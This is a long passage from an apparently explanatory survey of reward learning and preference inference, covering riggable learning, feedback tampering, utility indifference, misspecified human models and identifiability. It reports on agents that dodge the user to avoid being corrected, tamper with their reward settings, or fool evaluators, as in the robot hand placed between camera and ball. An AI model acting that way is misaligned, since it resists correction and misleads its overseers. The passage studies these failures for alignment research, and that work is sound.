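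What the counterfactual agent can learn depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default in the gridworld were to walk straight to the money, neither parent would speak in the hypothetical history. The original rule would then leave the careers at even odds in every environment, so the counterfactual agent could never learn anything by asking. The AI must also predict what would have happened under the default, which is easy with two parents on a grid and much harder with real people over months or years.

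An appendix to the paper gives an algebraic alternative, which adds a correction to the reward function after each action so that the expected result stays the same. This makes any process unriggable, but it can produce reward functions outside the range of the original candidates, such as 1.5 times one candidate minus 0.5 times another.

### Tampering with feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats the same problem as one kind of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that provides its rewards. In this kind, called feedback tampering, the agent influences the information that people use to train or correct its reward function.

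In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, she corrects it. The agent can also step on two special squares to change the settings for rocks and diamonds itself. Different designs lead to different behaviour:

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
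|---|---|
| The reward it will actually receive | Sets both items to pay 1 and collects both |
| Its current reward function, taking into account that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, ignoring any later change | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| The user's intended reward function, with her correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds |
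| The reward function it would have had under a safe default policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user makes the naive mistake from "Cake or Death", since it protects its current values from an answer that would change them. The agent that treats the user's correction as evidence is the Bayesian learner from the holiday example. In its model, its actions cannot change the intended reward function.

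Everitt and colleagues point out that this agent may still try to get information by unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The agent also never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot learn from data how the user's statements relate to that function. The designer has to specify this relation, and the usual Boltzmann-rational model does not describe statements the agent has corrupted. An agent using the counterfactual method does not need this specification if it can learn how users correct reward functions, and if users would correct them in the same way under the default policy. Both methods can require a lot of computing power.

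### Making the AI indifferent

Armstrong's 2015 paper takes a different approach, which drops the probabilities over utility functions. The agent maximises one utility function u until it receives a signal to switch to another, v. At the switch, the design adds a compensation, so that the agent's new objective is

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails)

A random process almost always lets the signal through, but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. The last term is the score the agent would have expected if the signal had been blocked. Suppose an agent that values deaths expects to score 3, but would expect only 1 after switching to cakes. The compensation subtracts 1 and adds 3, so its expected total is 3 whether it switches or not. Armstrong proves that such an agent maximises u before the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

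Indifference has its own drawbacks. The agent will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. It may neglect the mechanism that delivers the signal, or build other agents without such a mechanism. It also has no incentive to find out what people want, so the designer has to arrange for it to receive the right signals.

### Rules that people can change later

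*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* acknowledges that a learning process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. The AI's behaviour affects whether people change the process and what they change it to, so it affects the reward function the AI can expect. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that hold up when the AI has a reason to look for exceptions. The paper leaves open whether there are processes that are almost unriggable and easier to specify and modify. One reader has questioned whether uninfluenceability, as the paper defines it, prevents manipulation in realistic settings.

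A fixed rule protects the learning process from the AI, but it also prevents people from repairing the rule when they discover that they wrote it badly. This conflicts with the reasons for deferring to people. Carey's sign error example showed why people need to be able to correct an AI whose model is wrong.

An AI may also change the preferences themselves. If the assistant sends Ana to the sea every summer, she may become a sea lover, and its own actions will have made its prediction correct. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with reward functions that change over time and respond to the AI's actions. It compares eight definitions of alignment for such an AI and finds that each one either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes restricting the AI's policies instead. The AI would try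 to improve a person's wellbeing, but only within limits set by her meta-preferences, including limits on how far it may shift what she wants or believes. The AI would still have to learn what those limits are, and it could presumably influence her answer too.

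## How much depends on the assumed model of the human?

An assistant that has no influence over Ana's choices still needs a model of how she makes them in order to interpret them. Suppose it starts from even odds on whether she prefers the mountains or the sea, and learns only that she once chose a weekend in the mountains over one by the sea. The trip it books for her depends on how it thinks she made that choice.

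| How Ana chose | Chance that a mountain lover picks the mountains | Chance that a sea lover picks the mountains | p after the weekend | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rationally, with β = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | Mountain trip |
| By habit, whatever her taste | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Flexible ticket |
| Against her taste, with β = −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | Sea trip |

The candidates, the scores, the prior and the evidence are the same throughout. Some people do choose against their taste, for example by using a free weekend to try a place they would never pay to visit.

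Now suppose the assistant is unsure whether Ana chose Boltzmann-rationally or by habit, and gives the Boltzmann model a probability of q. Its probability that she is a mountain lover is then

0.73q + 0.5(1 − q)

This passes 0.6, the point at which the mountain trip beats the flexible ticket, when q is about 0.43. An assistant with q at 0.4 buys the ticket and one with q at 0.5 books the mountains, although both began with even odds on her taste. Seeing her go to the mountains for the weekend doesn't change q, because both human models gave that choice a probability of 0.5 when averaged over the two tastes. If the assistant instead divides its belief equally between the Boltzmann model and its opposite, the two cancel out and p stays at 0.5.

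Longer records help only if the human models predict different records. Suppose that a habit means always returning to the place she first went to by chance, and that q starts at 0.5.

| Mountain weekends in a row | Probability of habit | p | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Mountain trip |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 | Mountain trip |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.63 | Mountain trip |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.61 | Mountain trip |
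| 5 | 0.83 | 0.59 | Flexible ticket |

After the fifth weekend in the mountains, the assistant stops booking mountain trips. A mountain lover with β = 0.1 picks the sea about one weekend in four, so each further weekend in the mountains without a trip to the sea makes habit a more likely explanation. An assistant that considered only the Boltzmann model would by then be 99% sure that she loves mountains. A mountain lover who always chose what she preferred would also go to the mountains every weekend, so observing more weekends could not distinguish her from someone who goes out of habit.

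The assistant could also ask Ana why she went. After one weekend, with q at 0.5, learning which human model is right would gain it 0.5 on average, because it would switch to the flexible ticket if she had gone out of habit. Asking which trip she wants would gain 3.8, if her answer is reliable.

### Inferring biases and preferences together

The same Bayesian update can use much richer models of the human than these. In an early demonstration, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) jointly inferred a person's preferences, beliefs and biases from a few short walks across a grid of streets.

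The bias studied was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where the constant k sets how steeply the value falls. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

In their main example, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Someone who preferred a doughnut would have gone there, and someone who preferred the café would have kept walking, so neither preference explains her route without a bias or an error.

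Discounting explains this, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Let k be 1, and let a doughnut be worth 5 on arrival. The café meal is worth 2 on arrival and another 8 one step later, when she feels well for having eaten it. At the start, the shop on her route is three steps away and the café is five. The doughnut is then worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the meal 2/6 + 8/7 = 1.48, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 5, while the meal, still two steps away, is worth 2/3 + 8/4 = 2.67. She goes in, although without discounting the meal is worth twice as much as the doughnut.

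Evans and colleagues call a walker like this naive because she plans as if her later self will share her current values. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Their algorithm treats five things as unknown: the walker's utilities, her beliefs about which places are open, her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the constant k, and how random her choices are. It starts with uniform priors over bounded ranges and calculates how probable the observed route is under each combination. From the walk that ends in the doughnut shop, it infers that either her choices are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, but not by enough for her to have resisted the doughnut.

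False beliefs allow more explanations of a choice. Suppose a noodle shop on the longer route has closed. A walker who takes that route and ends up at the café may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Her route supports a high value for noodles only to the extent that she believed the shop was open.

Allowing for bias can reverse the conclusion suggested by a simple count of choices. Evans and colleagues gave the algorithm three walks, two ending at the doughnut chain and one at the café. When the algorithm allowed for time inconsistency, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café. A version that didn't allow for it inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. The 0.59 also depended on the prior over human models, and it rose when the researchers gave very random behaviour a lower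 prior probability.

To check whether such inferences were sensible, they asked people to make them. One group of 120 participants, who had seen the walker choose the café before and knew that her beliefs were accurate, rated explanations for the single walks. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other participants, who lacked that information, wrote their own explanations. The algorithm and these participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency.

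In the test with three walks, 54% of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to the algorithm's 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Even if the participants and the algorithm agreed, both could be wrong about the walker, whose preferences were never known independently. Evans and colleagues said that finding another standard was a priority.

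### Confident mistakes

Joint inference can find the right explanation only if the list of human models includes it. A model is misspecified if it leaves out the truth, and no amount of updating can then reach it. In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans collected ways this leads to wrong conclusions about what people value.

Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it causes her 1 unit of tedium, and finishing it brings a reward of R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. Alice cares about the paper but puts it off until the last possible day.

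Steinhardt and Evans ran two versions of Bayesian inference on her behaviour. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of procrastination, it assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, which would mean the paper was not worth writing. When she finally wrote it, the algorithm attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise, so after nine days of observation its estimate of R was almost back at its starting point. The second version allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

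An assistant using the first version would have been most confident when its help would have been most useful. On the sixth day, it might have cleared Alice's calendar to make room for something else.

An algorithm may also infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew this may infer that she likes walking. If someone keeps forgetting his password, the algorithm may infer that he enjoys resetting it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes Ben taking a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Earlier evidence that he hates anchovies would favour the second explanation, but an algorithm can reach it only if its human model allows for misread labels.

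The designer also has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. If the designer labels the blow as an action, the software treats it as evidence about the pilot's values, even though it is disputed whether reflexes are actions.

The human model that predicts behaviour best can still be wrong, so choosing a model by its predictive accuracy is an imperfect safeguard. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A theory that includes the goal but gets her schedule wrong on two days scores 98%. If a short cut to the goal appeared on day 50, she would take it, but the higher-scoring theory would predict another 50 days of the boring task.

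Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a closer look at the way she works would show signs of the goal, so the deeper theory would predict better. They reply that deeper theories don't always predict better in practice. When they wrote, the most successful language models treated text essentially as a chain of words. Models built on grammatical trees predicted text less well, even though linguists believed that sentences have a tree structure.

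Predicting a person's choices perfectly would not be enough to identify their values. One example from the literature is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances. Someone who knows about addiction may still doubt that theory, and would not want an AI to offer him cigarettes. The doubt comes from a view about which of his choices express his values, and an AI could not learn that view by observing more of his choices.

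De Font-Reaulx considers a related case, in which a person smokes only because he falsely believes it is harmless. An AI with a perfect human model would know both that he wants to smoke and that he would stop if he were better informed. It would still have to decide whether to act on his current preference or his informed one.

### Which errors are harmless?

Every human model is wrong in some respect, so a designer needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this question mathematically for the standard models. They treat a human model as a function that takes a reward function and returns behaviour, which other researchers call a planner.

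Let f be the planner that the algorithm assumes, g the person's actual planner, and R* her true reward function. With unlimited data, the algorithm settles on some reward function R_H that would produce her behaviour if f were correct:

f(R_H) = g(R*)

The error is harmless if every R_H that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires R_H and R* to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

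| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The maximum causal entropy planner describes a person who maximises her reward plus a bonus for randomness in her actions. The perfectly optimal planner does worst, and cannot recover the whole ranking even from a person who really is optimal, because her behaviour shows only which actions are best.

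A wrong β can change the assistant's choice when data is scarce, even though the Boltzmann planner tolerates the error when data is unlimited. If Ana's real β is 0.03 and the assistant assumes 0.1, unlimited observations lead it to infer gaps between her scores that are three-tenths of their true size. A mountain lover's scores of 10 and 0 become 3 and 0, so the ranking stays the same. After a single weekend, however, the assumed β determines how far p moves, which is why lowering it from 0.1 to 0.03 changed the booking in the holiday example. The error would also matter if the assistant had to weigh Ana's holiday against another person's, because her preferences would seem milder than they are.

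None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of how actions change the world, by either standard. Skalse and Abate prove this for a much larger class that they think includes most natural planners. They found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often pick the discount rate fairly arbitrarily. Suppose Ana chooses a weekend away now, worth 6 to her, over a week away next year, worth 10, because she counts next year's pleasures at half their value. An assistant that assumes she doesn't discount will infer that she likes the weekend better than the week. It will then book the weekend even when she could have the week now.

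In these proofs, even a tiny error in the ranking counts as failure. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking, but left this for later work. They also pointed out that prior knowledge can remove the problem. For example, if a designer knows that the person gets a reward from only one kind of event, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are best.

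*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the strict standard with a distance between reward functions. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. Computing it involves first removing differences that don't affect the ranking and putting both functions on a common scale. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's would not work, because multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a huge difference without changing the ranking, and two functions with tiny rewards can be almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

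Even under this gentler standard, they found that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. This is a worst-case result, because they call a planner robust only if the error stays small for every reward function the person might have. Some people's reward functions may be easier to recover, but a designer who has not yet learned Ana's cannot assume hers is one of them.

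### Biases can carry information

A person's irrationality misleads an AI that mistakes it for preferences, but an AI that understands the irrationality can learn from it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people, because nobody can check an inference about a real person's reward function against the truth.

They began with the standard equation for choosing the best action over many steps and changed one part at a time. Raising or lowering the probability of good outcomes produced optimists and pessimists. Shortening the planning horizon produced short-sighted people, and changing how rewards register produced people who feel losses more than gains. They also included hyperbolic discounting and Boltzmann-rational choice. Each simulated person then acted in 20 small random environments, with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions.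 A Bayesian observer who knew how the person departed from the standard equation, and by how much, inferred the person's reward function from up to 30 of their steps.

With 30 steps, the observer learned more from a bias of the right strength than from perfect rationality. This held for every type of bias except the one in how people register gains and losses. Optimists with one particular strength of bias were the most informative. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

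Chan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a driver on a motorway. A rational driver can see that overtaking isn't worthwhile, so she merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so only her behaviour reveals her preference.

The same thing happens if Ana chooses freely among all three bookings. A perfectly rational mountain lover always picks the mountain trip, whatever the flexible ticket is worth to her. A mountain lover with β at 0.1 picks the ticket 33% of the time if it is worth 6 to her and 25% if it is worth 2.

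This advantage requires the right human model. When the observer treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In the holiday example, suppose Ana picks the place she prefers on only 27% of weekends, as in the opening table. An assistant that assumes β = 0.1 books whichever trip she took and gets her 2.7 on average. If it ignored her weekend choice, it would buy the flexible ticket, worth 6. With the correct model, it would book the opposite trip, worth 7.3 on average.

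Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. They argue that it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally. Their simulations only partly support this, because each simulated person had one bias of a known kind. Real people have several at once, and an observer would first have to identify them.

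### What the evaluator believes she saw

Developers now often train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' behaviour, so the relevant model of the human has to describe evaluators. An evaluator with clear preferences who reports them honestly can still give misleading feedback if she is wrong about what the system did. In a 2017 experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, where it seemed to be holding the ball.

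Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a rating of the behaviour the evaluator believes took place. If the AI knows she thought the hand was holding the ball, it can take her good rating as evidence that she values grasping, even though she was mistaken.

In their model, the evaluator cares about a list of features, each with a fixed value to her. The true worth of a behaviour is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Her rating is the same sum, but it uses how strongly she believes each feature is present. The AI knows her beliefs but not her values.

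Suppose the feature "hand near the ball" has value r₁ and "ball grasped" has value r₂. The hand is near the ball but has not grasped it, and the evaluator, who believes it has done both, gives a rating of 5. An AI that assumes she rated what actually happened concludes that r₁ = 5, and learns to hold its hand in front of balls. An AI that models her beliefs concludes only that r₁ + r₂ = 5, and needs another observation to determine each value. If she then sees from the side that the hand has missed and gives a rating of 0, it can conclude that r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 5.

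Lang and Forré work out how much ambiguity remains in general, and call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. One condition that guarantees completeness is that adding and scaling the human's beliefs about what she sees can produce every combination of features that can occur. The front view alone does not meet this condition because she always believes the two features occur together.

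Nobody has a full list of the features that matter to an evaluator, let alone an exact account of her beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model can stand in for the true model if it covers the true model, meaning that it can represent every pattern of values and ratings the true model allows. A model does this if a linear map takes its features to hers and is consistent with her beliefs about each observation. A covering model that is also complete leads to the right values. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain human concepts among many others.

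The work is purely theoretical, and it shifts the difficulty from working out the evaluator's values to working out her beliefs. If the AI wrongly infers that the evaluator was fooled, it will discount accurate criticism. The suggestion also relies on a large AI model to represent what people believe about AI behaviour, and Lang and Forré leave testing this to future experiments.

### Joint inference on language models

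*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) applies joint inference to language models instead of people. The researchers gave each model written instructions about what to value, watched it play games, and inferred its preferences from its moves. They could then compare the inferred preferences with the instructions, a target that studies of people lack.

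The subjects were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 profiles, 23 of which specified a balance between material payoffs, equality and the environment. Some profiles directed the model to care about its own payoff, some about its partner's, and some about both. The models played three games of one to five rounds:

- In a public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players together.
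- In a collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
- In a common-pool game, both players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

The partner followed a fixed rule included in the prompt. The researchers used 500 scenarios for each game, model and profile, and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure how consistent the choices were.

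Their human model, here applied to machines, gives action a in situation s the probability

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full(a | s) + ω · p_one(a | s)] + ε/n

The term p_full describes a Boltzmann choice by a player who plans to the end of the game, and p_one describes a Boltzmann choice by a player who looks only one step ahead. The weight ω is the probability of looking only one step ahead. With probability ε, the player picks at random among the n actions. Other parameters set the Boltzmann constant, the discounting and the tendency to repeat the last move. The priors favour far-sighted, consistent play, so the inference attributes a bias to the player only when the observed moves support it. Abels and colleagues also fix the total size of the preference weights, because otherwise a player with strong preferences and erratic choices would look the same as one with weak preferences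 and steady choices.

The inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. Extreme instructions were recovered most clearly. Profiles that gave no weight to the partner's payoff led to an average inferred share of 0.05, and profiles that gave it all the weight led to 0.93. Finer differences were partly lost, since intended material weights of one third and one half were inferred as 0.47 and 0.48. The game could also affect the inferred weights. Instructions to care only about the environment produced an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

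Abels and colleagues then tested predictions on scenarios they had left out of the fitting. Inferring preferences and biases together predicted the moves better than assuming the instructed preferences and inferring only the biases, and generally better than inferring preferences while assuming nearly perfect play. Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted moves in another at least as accurately as assuming the model would follow its instructions optimally. They did slightly worse in a few cases, such as when the researchers applied Muse's common-pool parameters to the public goods game.

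The models also took 15 standard or newly designed tests of preferences, most of them one-off choices about dividing money or paying for environmental benefits. Without any instructions about values, all three models gave their own and their partner's payoffs about equal weight in these tests. In the games, they gave their partner's payoffs almost no weight. Short-sighted planning can't explain the gap, because it persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. An AI that learned a person's values from simple hypothetical choices might face the same problem, though the experiment doesn't show that people behave this way.

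The instructions are also an imperfect standard. When an inferred weight differs from the instructed one, the inference may be wrong, or the language model may not have adopted the preference it was given. Better predictions on new scenarios suggest that at least some of the differences are real features of the models' behaviour. But as the cases of Bob and the 99 boring days show, a good prediction can come from the wrong division between preference and bias. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the two jointly does not separate them uniquely. They tested only one wording of each profile, and only partners whose rules the player knew in advance. If the models had needed to guess how their partners would behave, a wrong guess could have been mistaken for a preference.

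## Can more data or simpler explanations remove the ambiguity?

An AI that estimates a person's preferences and biases together may still have several explanations for the same behaviour. It could collect more observations or prefer the simplest explanation. More observations help a good deal if the AI already has the right human model, but much less if it also has to work out that model.

### Unlimited data about a perfect chooser

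Suppose Ana always makes the best available choice, and the assistant knows both this and what she would do in every situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the reward functions that fit such data. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

(P_π − P_a) · (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0 for every action a

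Here R lists the reward in each state, and γ is the discount factor. P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states when the person behaves as observed, and P_a holds those for action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state if she carries on as observed. The condition therefore requires one step of her observed behaviour to lead to states worth at least as much as those reached by one step of action a.

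For a single booking, this means only that the trip Ana picks scores at least as high as the others. If she picks the mountains, her choice fits scores of 10 for the mountains, 6 for the flexible ticket and 0 for the sea. It also fits scores of 10, 2 and 0, and even a score of zero for everything, because any choice is optimal when nothing gives her any reward. Watching her make the same choice again does not rule out any more scores.

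Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call this representational unidentifiability, since the functions are different ways of writing the same incentives. It doesn't matter for an AI that is sure of one person's reward function, but the scale does matter if the AI averages that function with others.

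They also treat the zero reward function as a representational problem. No series of experiments can rule it out, because a person who cares about nothing might do anything, including behave exactly like a mountain lover. They therefore count an algorithm as successful if it identifies the preferences of everyone who cares about something, even if it is wrong about people who don't.

### Several environments

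The rest of the ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call experimental, shrinks if the assistant can watch Ana choose under different conditions. Let the sea trip be worth 0, the mountain trip 1, and the flexible ticket v. The true value of v is 0.6, but the assistant doesn't know this. It offers her either the ticket or a gamble with a 50% chance of the mountains and a 50% chance of the sea. She takes the ticket, so v is at least 0.5. When the chance of the mountains is 75%, she takes the gamble, so v is at most 0.75. At 62.5% she gambles again, which leaves v between 0.5 and 0.625. Each choice halves the range, so seven choices locate v to within 0.01.

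Amin and Singh prove that if a learner can set any transition probabilities on a fixed list of states and actions, a small, logarithmic number of experiments reveals as much about the reward function as behaviour ever could. A psychologist studying a mouse has similar freedom, because she can rebuild the maze. If the learner must instead choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best possible strategy.

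Letting the human actively teach the robot does not remove the need for varied environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original form of the assistance game, allows this teaching but considers only one environment, so some of the ambiguity remains.

The method also requires Ana to choose optimally in every environment. If she treats a 75% chance of the mountains as an even chance, she will take the ticket instead of the second gamble, and the assistant will conclude that v is at least 0.75. Further gambles would then narrow the estimate around a wrong value.

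### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the analysis to other kinds of data. They treat each kind as a function that takes the true reward function and returns what the learner would see with unlimited observations. If two reward functions give the same output, the learner cannot tell them apart from that kind of data. They also treat each use of a learned reward function as a function that takes the reward function and returns a result. The data are good enough for a use if any two reward functions that the learner cannot tell apart give the same result in that use.

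The first of two common kinds of difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state. In effect, the person gains a bonus on arriving in a state and loses it on leaving one step later. The factor γ makes the two amounts equal after discounting, so they cancel out. A learned reward function could therefore give Ana a large bonus for standing in an airport without changing any of her trips.

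The other difference concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose a sea trip is sunny half the time, and is worth 10 to Ana in sunshine and 2 in rain, so its average worth is 6. If the trip were worth 2 in sunshine and 10 in rain, the average would be the same, and so would her behaviour.

| What the assistant observes without limit | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any difference that leaves the best actions in every state unchanged |
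| Boltzmann-rational behaviour, with a known β | Shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible results of an action |
| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything except their order and which of them are zero |
| The same comparisons with Boltzmann errors and a known β | Only the rewards for impossible events |
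| Preferences between gambles over whole histories | The scale, some kinds of shaping, and the rewards for events that cannot be reached |

Error-free comparisons show only which of two scores is higher, but the frequency of Boltzmann-rational mistakes also shows how large the gap is, as in Ana's choice among the three bookings. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the errors. If Ana picked the wrong trip 10% of the time regardless of the scores, the frequency would reveal nothing about the gap. Measuring the gap also takes a lot of data. With β = 0.1, she chooses the mountains over the flexible ticket 60% of the time if the ticket is worth 6 and 69% if it is worth 2. After 100 comparisons, the observed frequency would still have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

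Most of the remaining ambiguity does no harm to an AI that only has to compute the best policy in the environment where it learned. The ambiguity left by error-free comparisons is an exception, because they give only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough when the AI faces risk. For example, a gamble with equal chances of the mountains and the sea is worth 5, which is less than a ticket worth 6 but more than a ticket worth 2.

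A new environment can make harmless ambiguity harmful. Suppose the assistant learned from Ana's trips in May, when half the days are sunny, and must now plan for August, when 90% are. An August trip is worth 9.2 with her real scores, but 2.8 with the scores for sunshine and rain swapped. Scores of −126.5 for sunshine and 138.5 for rain also average 6 in May, but they make an August trip worth −100. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the two environments, a reward function can fit the old data perfectly and still give that action any expected reward in the new environment.

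This result applies to optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and even to data that reveal the long-run value of every action. But it requires that the reward can vary with an action's result. If the reward depended only on the state and the action, it would not be possible to shift reward between sunshine and rain.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, if each reveals something the other doesn't. But most kinds of data have similar gaps within one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. For example, if the assistant could work out the average value of Ana's trips in both May and August, only her real scores would fit. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also found less ambiguity when they combined several tasks. They study entropy-regularised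 problems, in which the person gets a bonus for randomness. Optimal behaviour alone would not identify the reward in these problems, but they show how to resolve the ambiguity.

### A person who is still learning

An observer learns less from someone who is still discovering her tastes if the observer knows only that her average regret shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who makes the same choice every time. Suppose Ana always books the mountains. She has no regret if the mountains are worth 1 and the other two bookings 0, and she also has none if all three are worth 1/3. The observer's predicted scores must be far from at least one of these possibilities in every round, so the total error can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

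A simple way to find the best action is to predict that the person wants whatever she chose last time. With rewards between 0 and 1, acting on these predictions loses at most 1 more in total reward than her own mistakes did. If there are several states, the observer remembers her last choice in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of states. This guarantee applies to the total reward, so it means little in states she rarely visits. Copying her last choice also doesn't help the assistant if the mountain trip sells out, because it doesn't show whether she would rather have the ticket or the sea.

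If her choices instead become Boltzmann-rational as she learns, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate the score of action a as

(1/β) · (log of a's share of the choices − average log share over all actions) + a constant

With β = 0.1, choice shares of 49% for the mountains, 33% for the ticket and 18% for the sea imply that the mountains score about 4 more than the ticket, and the ticket about 6 more than the sea. The guarantee is weaker when an option is rarely chosen, because its share is hard to estimate. The observer also has to know β, because a wrong value rescales every gap between scores.

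### Three explanations for one choice

All these results assume a known link between what a person wants and what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (R, p), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns R into behaviour. The AI knows the person's entire policy π, and a pair is compatible with it if p(R) = π.

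The difficulty appears even with one state and two actions. Ana can go to the mountains or the sea, and she goes to the mountains.

| Planner | Reward for the mountains | Reward for the sea | Predicted choice | What an AI maximising this reward would book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Mountains | Mountains |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Mountains | Sea |
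| Indifferent: goes to the mountains whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Mountains | Either |

All three pairs predict the same choice but imply different bookings. If the assistant gives them equal probability, they cancel out, as the Boltzmann model and its opposite did.

New environments do not help here, because the policy already covers every environment. In the experiment with gambles, an anti-rational Ana with every score reversed would make the same seven choices as a rational Ana with the original scores.

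In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. For any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function it is given and returns that policy, so it can be paired with any reward function. Without further assumptions, the AI therefore cannot rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible, according to a bound the paper takes from earlier work.

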